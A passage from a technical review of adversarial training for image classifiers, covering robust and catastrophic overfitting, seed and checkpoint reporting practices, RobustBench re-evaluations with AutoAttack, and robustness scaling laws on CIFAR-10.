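$$L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}} = (B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}) + (G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}})$$

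The first bracket is the improvement in the best model. The second is the reduction in the gap, most of which early stopping would have provided anyway. Applied to the ResNet-18 results, with PGD training as the old method, the formula gives:

| New method | Attack | Gain at last checkpoint | From a better best model | From a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | PGD, 20 steps | 10.3 points | 2.6 | 7.7 |
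| BETA-AT, 5 steps | PGD-10 | 3.3 points | −2.7 | 6.0 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | PGD-10 | 5.5 points | −1.1 | 6.6 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | PGD-10 | 8.8 points | 3.2 | 5.6 |

A method can shrink the gap by lowering the peak, because a network that never learned much robustness has little to lose. In Rice and colleagues' trials, the heaviest ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties made the training and test curves match, with no overfitting, because the network could no longer fit even the training images well. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect with γ = 0.02, which gave the smallest difference between training and test accuracy but lowered both.

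Papers define both "best" and "last" differently. For "last", Rice and colleagues average five epochs, while Wu and colleagues use one. These differences alone may explain a gap of a few tenths of a point between papers.

A small gap is useful even when the peak is no higher. The researcher can use the final weights without holding back training images or attacking a validation set after every epoch, and a small mistake in the length of the run does little harm. A small gap can also make weight averaging more effective, as the mixup result shows.

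## Fast adversarial training, where some runs collapse

PGD training with ten attack steps computes eleven gradients per weight update, ten for the attack and one for the update. Single-step or "fast" adversarial training needs only two. This suits anyone training many networks, but some runs lose nearly all their robustness to PGD partway through. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a frequent problem. The way a paper reports its failed runs can change a method's score by 20 points, far more than the few tenths of a point that usually come from choosing a checkpoint on the test set.

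### What a single step saves

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter timed how long several methods took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The seven-step PGD training of Mądry and colleagues took almost 83 hours on their hardware, and single-step training took 6.3 minutes. Most of that difference came from other changes Wong and colleagues made, which were a different network, half-precision arithmetic, and a cyclic learning rate that needs far fewer epochs. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using a single step made training about 2.8 times faster.

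### One step from a random start

Earlier single-step training applied FGSM to the original image, and the resulting networks failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues started from a random point instead:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \Pi\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_0,\,y))\big)$$

Fast adversarial training takes a single step of PGD with step size α and trains the network on the resulting image $x+\delta$. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with accuracy measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

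| Training attack | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% |
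| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

According to the paper's abstract, the random-start method is as effective as PGD training, which is true if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for their own network. The best single-step version is 4.6 points behind PGD training with the newer schedule.

Both versions that collapsed trained only on the largest allowed changes to each colour value. From the original image, a step of 8/255 always takes a value to one end of its allowed range. A step of 16/255 does the same from any starting point, because even a value that starts at −8 ends at +8. With a step of 10/255, a value that starts at −5 ends at +5, and about three in eight values finish between the extremes. Wong and colleagues suggest that the collapsed networks learned to resist only the extreme values. When they attacked one of these networks with PGD, the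 changes fell between the extremes more often than they did on a robust network.

### Detecting a collapse on training images

A collapsed network still resists the one-step attack, so the training loss doesn't show the collapse, but a longer attack on the same training images shows it immediately. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one training batch of 128 images and stopped if accuracy dropped suddenly. At 45% accuracy, the standard error on 128 images is 4.4 points, which is small enough to recognise a fall to zero.

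Stopping early recovered about 40% robust accuracy but left clean accuracy near 71%, about 14 points below the full runs. The stopped runs had used roughly two thirds of the usual training time, and the cyclic schedule had not yet lowered the learning rate, so these networks were probably undertrained.

As Rice and colleagues point out, this check cannot detect robust overfitting, because there the network still resists attacks on its training images.

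Single-step training can lead to both collapse and the slower, ordinary decline in robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues used the random-start method on their 200-epoch schedule, the recommended step of 10/255 eventually caused a collapse. Cutting the step to 7/255 prevented this, but robust error under PGD-10 still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end. The final network kept about 40% robust accuracy, so this was the ordinary decline. A 50-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate avoided both problems and ended at 53.2% robust error.

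A step size that avoids collapse on one schedule can therefore fail on a longer one. The network trained with the smaller step was also at least 7 points behind PGD training at the best checkpoint. Under the ℓ2 budget, single-step training was only 0.8 points behind.

### A common protocol for fast methods

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements more than twenty methods and trains them all under one protocol. On CIFAR-10, the protocol uses ResNet-18, 100 epochs, batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, label smoothing of 0.4 and a running average of the weights with τ = 0.9995. Pan and Yao select the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images and score it with AutoAttack and other attacks. They repeat each run with three seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

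The results below include three newer single-step methods. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, LIET removes label information during training, and ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35 ± 0.14% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 minutes |
| PGD training, averaged weights | 82.36 ± 0.32% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 minutes |
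| NuAT | 80.98 ± 0.91% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68 ± 0.51% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 ± 4.65% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM, original image | 69.17 ± 0.95% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 minutes |
| ELLE | 77.78 ± 8.82% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 minutes |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, these methods surpass only PGD training without weight averaging, although Pan and Yao say they applied averaging to every method. NuAT and LIET still do well against PGD training with averaged weights, coming within half a point of it in about 40% of the training time.

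ELLE's mean of 32.46% and standard deviation of 25.27 over three runs are consistent with two networks near 47% and one near 3%, so the mean describes none of them. Here the large standard deviation reveals the collapse. FGSM from the original image has a standard deviation of only 0.30, yet the same method collapsed to 0.00% in the experiments of Wong and colleagues.

### A collapse followed batch by batch

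Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reran that method under the benchmark's protocol with three seeds, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch, as measured from checkpoints saved every 25 batches.

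Over one interval of 100 batches, the current network's PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while the copy with averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. The benchmark's score of 37.28% can therefore come from a network that is still robust even though its training run collapsed. In the benchmark's released training curves, Pan found 11 collapsed runs on CIFAR-10. The averaged copy never collapsed in seven of them, and in the other four it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current network.

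Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the same 100 batches. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10 fell from 0.82 to zero, so the one-step attack no longer pointed towards the harmful changes.

To find out why training does not repair the damage, Pan tested networks on the straight line between the averaged weights $\bar{w}$ and the current weights $w$:

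$$w(\lambda) = \bar{w} + \lambda\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Along this line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. After the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value over the same distance. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is almost zero in this direction, so nothing pushes the weights back. Pan therefore calls the movement "drift". The measurements support this description for these runs, but the accompanying mathematical argument is informal.

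An attack used to detect the collapse has to be strong enough to reveal it. After the collapse, accuracy under three steps of PGD, each of 2/255, rose to 86%. The five-step check worked for Wong and colleagues, but a shorter one could have made the collapse look like an improvement.

### Resetting the weights

Pan proposes a guard against collapse. After each epoch, the guard compares the current network's PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images with the best value so far. If accuracy has dropped by more than 8 points, it replaces the weights with their running average and training continues. It resets the weights this way at most five times in a run, with at least three epochs between resets.

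Pan added the guard to a new single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Without the guard, two of the four runs collapsed, scoring 7.57% and 7.48% under AutoAttack. The other two averaged 50.67%, so the overall mean was 29.1%. With the guard, the four runs scored 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61% and 50.60%. Their mean of 50.45% is level with PGD training with averaged weights.

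These two sets of runs are weaker evidence for the guard than they look. The guard reset the weights in only one of the four guarded runs. One seed that collapsed without the guard finished normally with it but had no resets, so the guard cannot have prevented a collapse in that run. A different sequence of random numbers may explain the change, since Pan reports that even adding measurements to the code alters which seeds collapse. If two of the eight runs were going to collapse with or without the guard, both would be in the unguarded group 21% of the time.

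A more convincing comparison uses two runs with the same seed, which were identical up to epoch 18. With the threshold at 8 points, the guard reset the weights at the first abnormal epoch, and the network finished at 50.61%. With the threshold at 10 points, the guard acted one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.94%. The guard also doesn't work for every method. FGSM from the original image reached only 38.34% with it, because the average drifts in that case too.

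Validation can also miss a collapse. In one failed run, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images was 59.2% at the end of training, while accuracy on the test images was 25.6% under 50 steps of PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation images, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them out of training. Selecting the best validation checkpoint kept a network with almost no robustness. The collapse was clearer from the network's clean accuracy, which was 92.6%, about 12 points above that of the healthy runs.

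### Reports that leave the collapse out

A paper can hide a collapse by reporting only a checkpoint saved before it, or only the seeds that didn't collapse. The reported scores may be accurate in both cases, but they mislead readers about how the method behaves when someone else runs it.

Suppose methods A and B are each run ten times. Eight runs of A finish with an average accuracy of 50.0% under AutoAttack, the best at 50.4%. The other two peak at 38% and then collapse to 0%. All ten runs of B finish close to 47.0%, the best at 47.3%.

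| What the paper reports | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Mean of the surviving runs | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Mean of all runs, each at its best checkpoint | 47.6% | 47.0% |
| Mean of all runs at the final checkpoint | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Collapsed runs | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Method A leads in the first three rows and trails by seven points in the fourth. Its mean of 40.0% is correct, but none of its runs scored close to that. Someone who can train several times and recognise a failed run may reasonably prefer method A, but method B is the better choice for someone who will train once and use the final weights.

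Choosing among seeds matters much less when no run collapses. The best of Pan's four runs guarded against collapse was only 0.16 points above their mean. Of the four unguarded runs, two collapsed, and the other two averaged more than 21 points above the mean of all four unguarded runs.

A few seeds give a poor estimate of how often a method fails. A method that collapses a fifth of the time has a 51% chance of showing no collapse in three runs. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Ten clean runs lower that limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to about 10%. Wong and colleagues used ten seeds to compare starting points and step sizes on MNIST. An older random-start method averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06, and theirs averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75.

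To judge a fast method, readers need to know how many runs were started, how many collapsed, and what test identified a collapse. The mean and spread of the surviving runs are useful but can't replace those counts. The paper should also give AutoAttack scores for both the selected and final checkpoints, and state whether any failed seeds were replaced.

Training time should also account for failed runs. Pan's method takes 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two hours for PGD training. If half the unguarded runs fail and nobody notices before the end, each usable network takes 2.1 hours on average, so the single-step method saves no time.

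## Published models attacked again by independent evaluators

A defence's designers usually choose the attack that tests it, and a weak attack raises the score they publish. Croce and Hein checked how often this happens by running AutoAttack on networks from 35 published defences. They used the original weights where available and retrained the other networks with the designers' code.

### Claimed and measured accuracy

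Croce and Hein's main comparison covers 49 deterministic networks across four datasets. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, with a difference of more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The only exception was the defence that Qin and colleagues had tested with up to 36,000 attack steps per image. On average, AutoAttack needed about as much computation as the original tests, so a lack of computing power does not explain most of the overestimates.

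The table gives examples for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget. Carmon and colleagues trained their 2019 network on the usual 50,000 images plus extra ones. The last row shows the defence that restricts a network's hidden space, whose designers had presented transfer tests as evidence against gradient masking.

| Network | Claimed | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 points |
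| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.4 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 53.42% | 4.6 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3.0 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 24.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | 40.0 |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.0 |

Of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks in this comparison, 18 have a measured score within 6 points of the claim, and the other 10 scored more than 11 points below it. For seven of those 10, accuracy was at least 13 points higher under APGD on the cross-entropy loss than under APGD on the targeted DLR loss. A designer who tested one of these seven networks only with cross-entropy PGD would have missed most of its weakness.

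The re-test also changed the ranking. Adversarial interpolation had the highest claimed score of the 28, at 68.7%, but dropped to 19th place, with a robust accuracy below that of the original Mądry network. Bilateral adversarial training dropped from second to 24th, and the network of Carmon and colleagues rose from third to first.

Under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five CIFAR-10 networks scored only 0.1 to 3.9 points below their claimed accuracies. Croce and Hein found larger gaps, of 5.9 to 37.7 points, when they tested six versions of randomised defences at 8/255. One version of JEM, a 2020 defence by Grathwohl and colleagues, fell from a claimed 47.6% to 9.9%.

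Some of the smaller differences may have other causes. Several papers reported results from only part of the test set, and a score near 53% on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points. A retrained copy may also come from a different checkpoint than the one in the paper. Neither problem can explain a loss of 20 or 30 points, or why nearly every score fell.

### The rules of RobustBench

Croce and colleagues turned this kind of re-test into a permanent leaderboard. They accept only networks that meet three restrictions:

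- **Usable gradients.** The gradient with respect to the image must not be zero almost everywhere. This excludes defences such as thermometer encoding, which need a specially built attack.
- **Deterministic prediction.** The same image must always get the same answer. With a randomised network, even the definition of robust accuracy changes, because an image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
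- **No optimization during prediction.** The network may not solve a separate minimization problem for each image before classifying it, since computing gradients through that process is very expensive or difficult.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They acknowledge that the limits could bias the leaderboard, and plan to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. Until then, readers cannot infer from such a defence's absence from the leaderboard whether it works.

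A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the weights, which its designers may share privately. The evaluators then run AutoAttack themselves. If the designers have run AutoAttack but haven't shared the weights, the evaluators can list the network temporarily and mark its result as unverified.

RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard has a separate column for the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. In the April 2026 copy, this figure is below the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 98 defended networks. The difference exceeds one percentage point for only four networks, two with MeanSparse, one with the Stable Neural ODE defence and one with k-Winners-Take-All.

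AutoAttack also raises a warning flag when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points, or 20 test images, after the white-box attacks have finished. k-Winners-Take-All prompted this rule. In the April copy, the flag marks that network and the Stable Neural ODE defence but neither MeanSparse entry, although BPDA lowered the MeanSparse scores by 2.2 and 3.1 points. The flag is "Unknown" for many older networks. A missing warning is therefore weak evidence that a score is accurate.

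The leaderboard marks entries that use extra data because additional images clearly improve both clean and robust accuracy. It does not count images from a generative model as extra data, although it usually mentions them in a note. A network trained on 300 million generated images can appear as one without extra data. The extra-data column is also inconsistent, since it marks both MeanSparse networks but not the networks they modify. Readers have to check the notes to compare training methods fairly.

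### From 44% to 74%

The network with the highest verified score in the April copy comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). The next table shows how scores rose from the Mądry network to this one. It includes a 2020 network by Gowal and colleagues that used extra photographs, and one from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

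| Network | Year | Architecture | Additional images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | WRN-28-10 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Rice and colleagues | 2020 | WRN-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | WRN-70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
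| *Better Diffusion Models* | 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leaderboard seems to have changed little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of the accuracy that networks lose when made robust, also counted 98 defended networks, the newest from 2024. Wang claims 76.4% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a new final layer, but that result comes from the shortened test and is not in the April copy.

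The four published defences at the bottom of the leaderboard have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Their clean accuracies are between 89% and 94%, similar to those of an undefended network. One of the four, a 2020 method called Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, had a reported robust accuracy of 15.5% but scored 0.26% on the leaderboard.

Another low entry allows a rare check on AutoAttack because it is a small network proven to be robust on at least 32.24% of the test images. Under AutoAttack, the network still classified 32.64% correctly, so the attack missed at most 40 images that some allowed change would cause the network to misclassify. The network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and AutoAttack may be less exact on larger networks trained without such proofs.

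### How much of the early gain came from early stopping

The network of Rice and colleagues is 9.4 points more robust than the Mądry network. Both networks use PGD training, but early stopping may not explain the whole difference, because the newer network is also twice as wide and its training used a larger weight decay.

Controlled experiments can roughly divide up the 9.4-point gap between the Mądry network and the leaderboard score of Rice and colleagues. In the study that introduced WOT, the final checkpoint of an ordinary adversarially trained WRN-34-10 scores 2.7 points above the Mądry network. Early stopping adds 5.0 points, which leaves the model 1.7 points below the score of Rice and colleagues.

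The experiments of Pang and colleagues give a similar division. With the weight decay from the Mądry code, the best checkpoint of their WRN-34-10 was 4.7 points above the Mądry network, and the larger weight decay added 3.5. That leaves 1.2 points, close to the 1.4-point gain that Rice and colleagues measured from doubling a network's width.

Early stopping therefore seems to account for about half of the 9.4 points. This is only an estimate, because the results come from separate studies and the effects may not be additive. For example, a network's width can change how much it overfits.

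### More images and larger networks

Early stopping cannot explain much of the later rise, because the checkpoints of the older networks in the comparison were already taken near their peak robust accuracy. Comparing models from the same research group shows the effect of extra images more clearly. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 to 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.87% with it, while clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10%.

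A larger network helps much more when it is trained on more images. Without extra data, the same researchers' WRN-34-20 scored 56.82%, only 0.3 points below their WRN-70-16. With extra data, their WRN-28-10 scored 62.76% and their WRN-70-16 scored 65.87%, a gap of 3.1 points. The comparison is not exact because the second pair differs more in size.

Generated images have a similar effect. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used one million of them, and a later study by Gowal and colleagues, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), used 100 million. RobustBench lists these results for three architectures:

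| Architecture | 1 million generated images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |

Going from the smallest architecture to the largest adds about 7.5 points in either column. For the same architecture, the later study's training adds only 1.8 to 2.7 points, despite using 100 times as many images. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. *Better Diffusion Models* used 20 million images from a newer kind of generator and reached 67.31% with a WRN-28-10, nearly 4 points above the earlier result with 100 million images. The training settings may account for some of that difference.

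Weight averaging has a smaller effect. A modified WRN-34 from 2021 scored 61.56% without it and 62.54% with it. Adversarial weight perturbation adds less when extra data are available. It raised TRADES by 3.1 points on the ordinary training set, but a WRN-28-10 trained with weight perturbation and extra data scored 60.04%, only 0.5 points above the network of Carmon and colleagues, which has the same architecture. Extra images and weight perturbation both reduce overfitting, so their benefits probably overlap in part.

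Croce and colleagues noted that the best entries were variants of PGD adversarial training with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. Bartoldson and colleagues continued in this direction, using the TRADES loss, ten-step PGD attacks, weight averaging and far more images.

### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether enough computation could solve CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, measured by FID, a score that is lower when generated images are more like real ones.

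They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss on attacked test images from the resources used to train it. If $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID, their main formula is equivalent to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + E\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

with $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$ and $E = 0.48$. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks with more images. Each falls slowly. A network ten times larger removes only about 42% of the first term, and ten times as many images remove about 41% of the second.

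Only better images lower the last term, however large the network and training set become. The term is about 0.56 for the best generator in the study, which has an FID of 1.65. A network of 366 million weights trained on 500 million images from that generator, roughly the size of the leaderboard model and its training run, has a predicted loss of about 0.70. Most of that loss would therefore remain even with unlimited computation, unless the images improved.

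Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss $L$ to accuracy with the linear formula $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. This gives about 74% for the network above and 84% for an unlimited network and training set with the same image quality. With perfect images, the limit is about 90%. These are accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack on the CW loss, and they are usually about one percentage point higher than accuracies under AutoAttack.

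The formula predicted the results for two image generators that were not used to fit it, which is good evidence that it works within the range of the experiments. The 90% limit is far outside that range. A more complicated formula in the same paper has $E = 0.52$, which would put the limit nearer 87% on the same line. A new training method or architecture could also change the constants.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the scaling laws to get a better result from the same amount of training computation. The earlier 70.69% network has 267 million weights, while theirs has 79 million, was trained on more images and reached 71.59%. But they estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors.

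### Images that people also get wrong

A limit below 100% could mean that the training method is inadequate or that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled each image and rated their confidence.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest were too unclear to recognise. The ℓ∞ budget is meant to preserve the true class, but by this test it failed to for about 7% of the whole test set.

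If people correctly labeled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy over all 10,000 images would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the limit from their scaling law. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and the attacks targeted the network. Attacks designed to fool people could lower human accuracy further.

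Some of the images were also difficult before the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it had already misclassified 632 of the 2,629. People averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked versions and about 25 points more on the clean ones, so they mislabelled roughly one clean photograph in nine.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher figure is reasonable for estimating how far the network is from human performance, but it would be unfair as a leaderboard score. This network got every removed image wrong, so removing them can only raise its score. Another network might have classified some of them correctly under attack and would lose credit for them. A fair list of invalid images would have to come from attacks on many networks.

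### The loss of clean accuracy

Leaderboard gains in robustness also don't show how much accuracy the networks lose on clean images. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 98 defended networks with several standards. The networks averaged 87.49%, 12.0 points below the 99.50% of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The ten most robust networks lost 5.9 points on average.

Part of that loss comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel matched each defended network to an ordinary one with the same or a similar architecture, the average loss fell to 7.6 points. Only 41 of the 96 networks in this comparison had an exact match, and their average loss was 7.9 points. For the large WRN-70-16, Bunzel substituted a WRN-40-8 with a clean accuracy of 95.34%, so the true loss for some of the newest networks is uncertain.

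The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a clean accuracy 5.8 points below that of the best classifier, but only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary WRN-28-10 listed on RobustBench, which scores 94.78%. That smaller network was trained without the 300 million generated images used for the larger one, so the 1.1-point gap probably understates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

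The average loss is smaller under the ℓ2 budget, at 7.7 points against the best classifier and 3.5 against a matched architecture. Bunzel attributes the smaller loss to the weaker attack.

### A new attack on the same test images

The evaluators run AutoAttack on the same 10,000 test images that the designers may have used to choose which checkpoint to release. If the designers chose a checkpoint partly because it happened to score well on those images, much of that chance advantage remains in its AutoAttack score.

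The network of Rice and colleagues was probably a checkpoint chosen by its test error, since their claimed robust accuracy of 58% matches, after rounding, the 41.8% robust error at the best-test checkpoint of their wider network. AutoAttack lowered the score to 53.42%. The 4.6-point drop shows how much PGD-10 had overestimated the network's robustness, but does not measure the selection bias.

Suppose a checkpoint scores 53% under PGD-10 and 48% under AutoAttack, and every image that survives AutoAttack also survives PGD-10. The per-image correlation between the two results is then 0.90, so most of the luck in the PGD-10 score should also appear in the AutoAttack score. Removing it would require new images or a checkpoint chosen without the test images.

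The entry rules that Croce and colleagues describe do not restrict how designers choose a checkpoint. The leaderboard does not list the method either, so readers cannot tell from it whether a network's checkpoint was chosen on a validation set or for its performance on the test set.

The test images also influenced the record-holding network, because Bartoldson and colleagues chose batch sizes and learning rates by comparing the accuracy of preliminary runs on attacked test images. They do not state which checkpoint of the final run they used. The resulting bias is probably small. They trained the final network separately, so chance gains in the preliminary runs would not fully carry over to it. Even if they had reported the best of ten equally good networks whose results had a correlation of 0.6, the expected bias would be about 0.4 points, compared with their 2.6-point lead over the previous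 record of 71.07%.

The rise of nearly 30 points since the Mądry network is far too large for selection bias to explain, and the gains from larger networks and better images appear in several independent entries.

Places in the middle of the leaderboard are much less certain. Seven networks score between 52.84% and 53.57%, including Rice and colleagues' network and TRADES, whose scores differ by 34 test images. If the results of two such networks have a correlation of 0.6, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.45 points from sampling error alone. A gain of a few tenths of a point from choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the test set could easily reverse their order.
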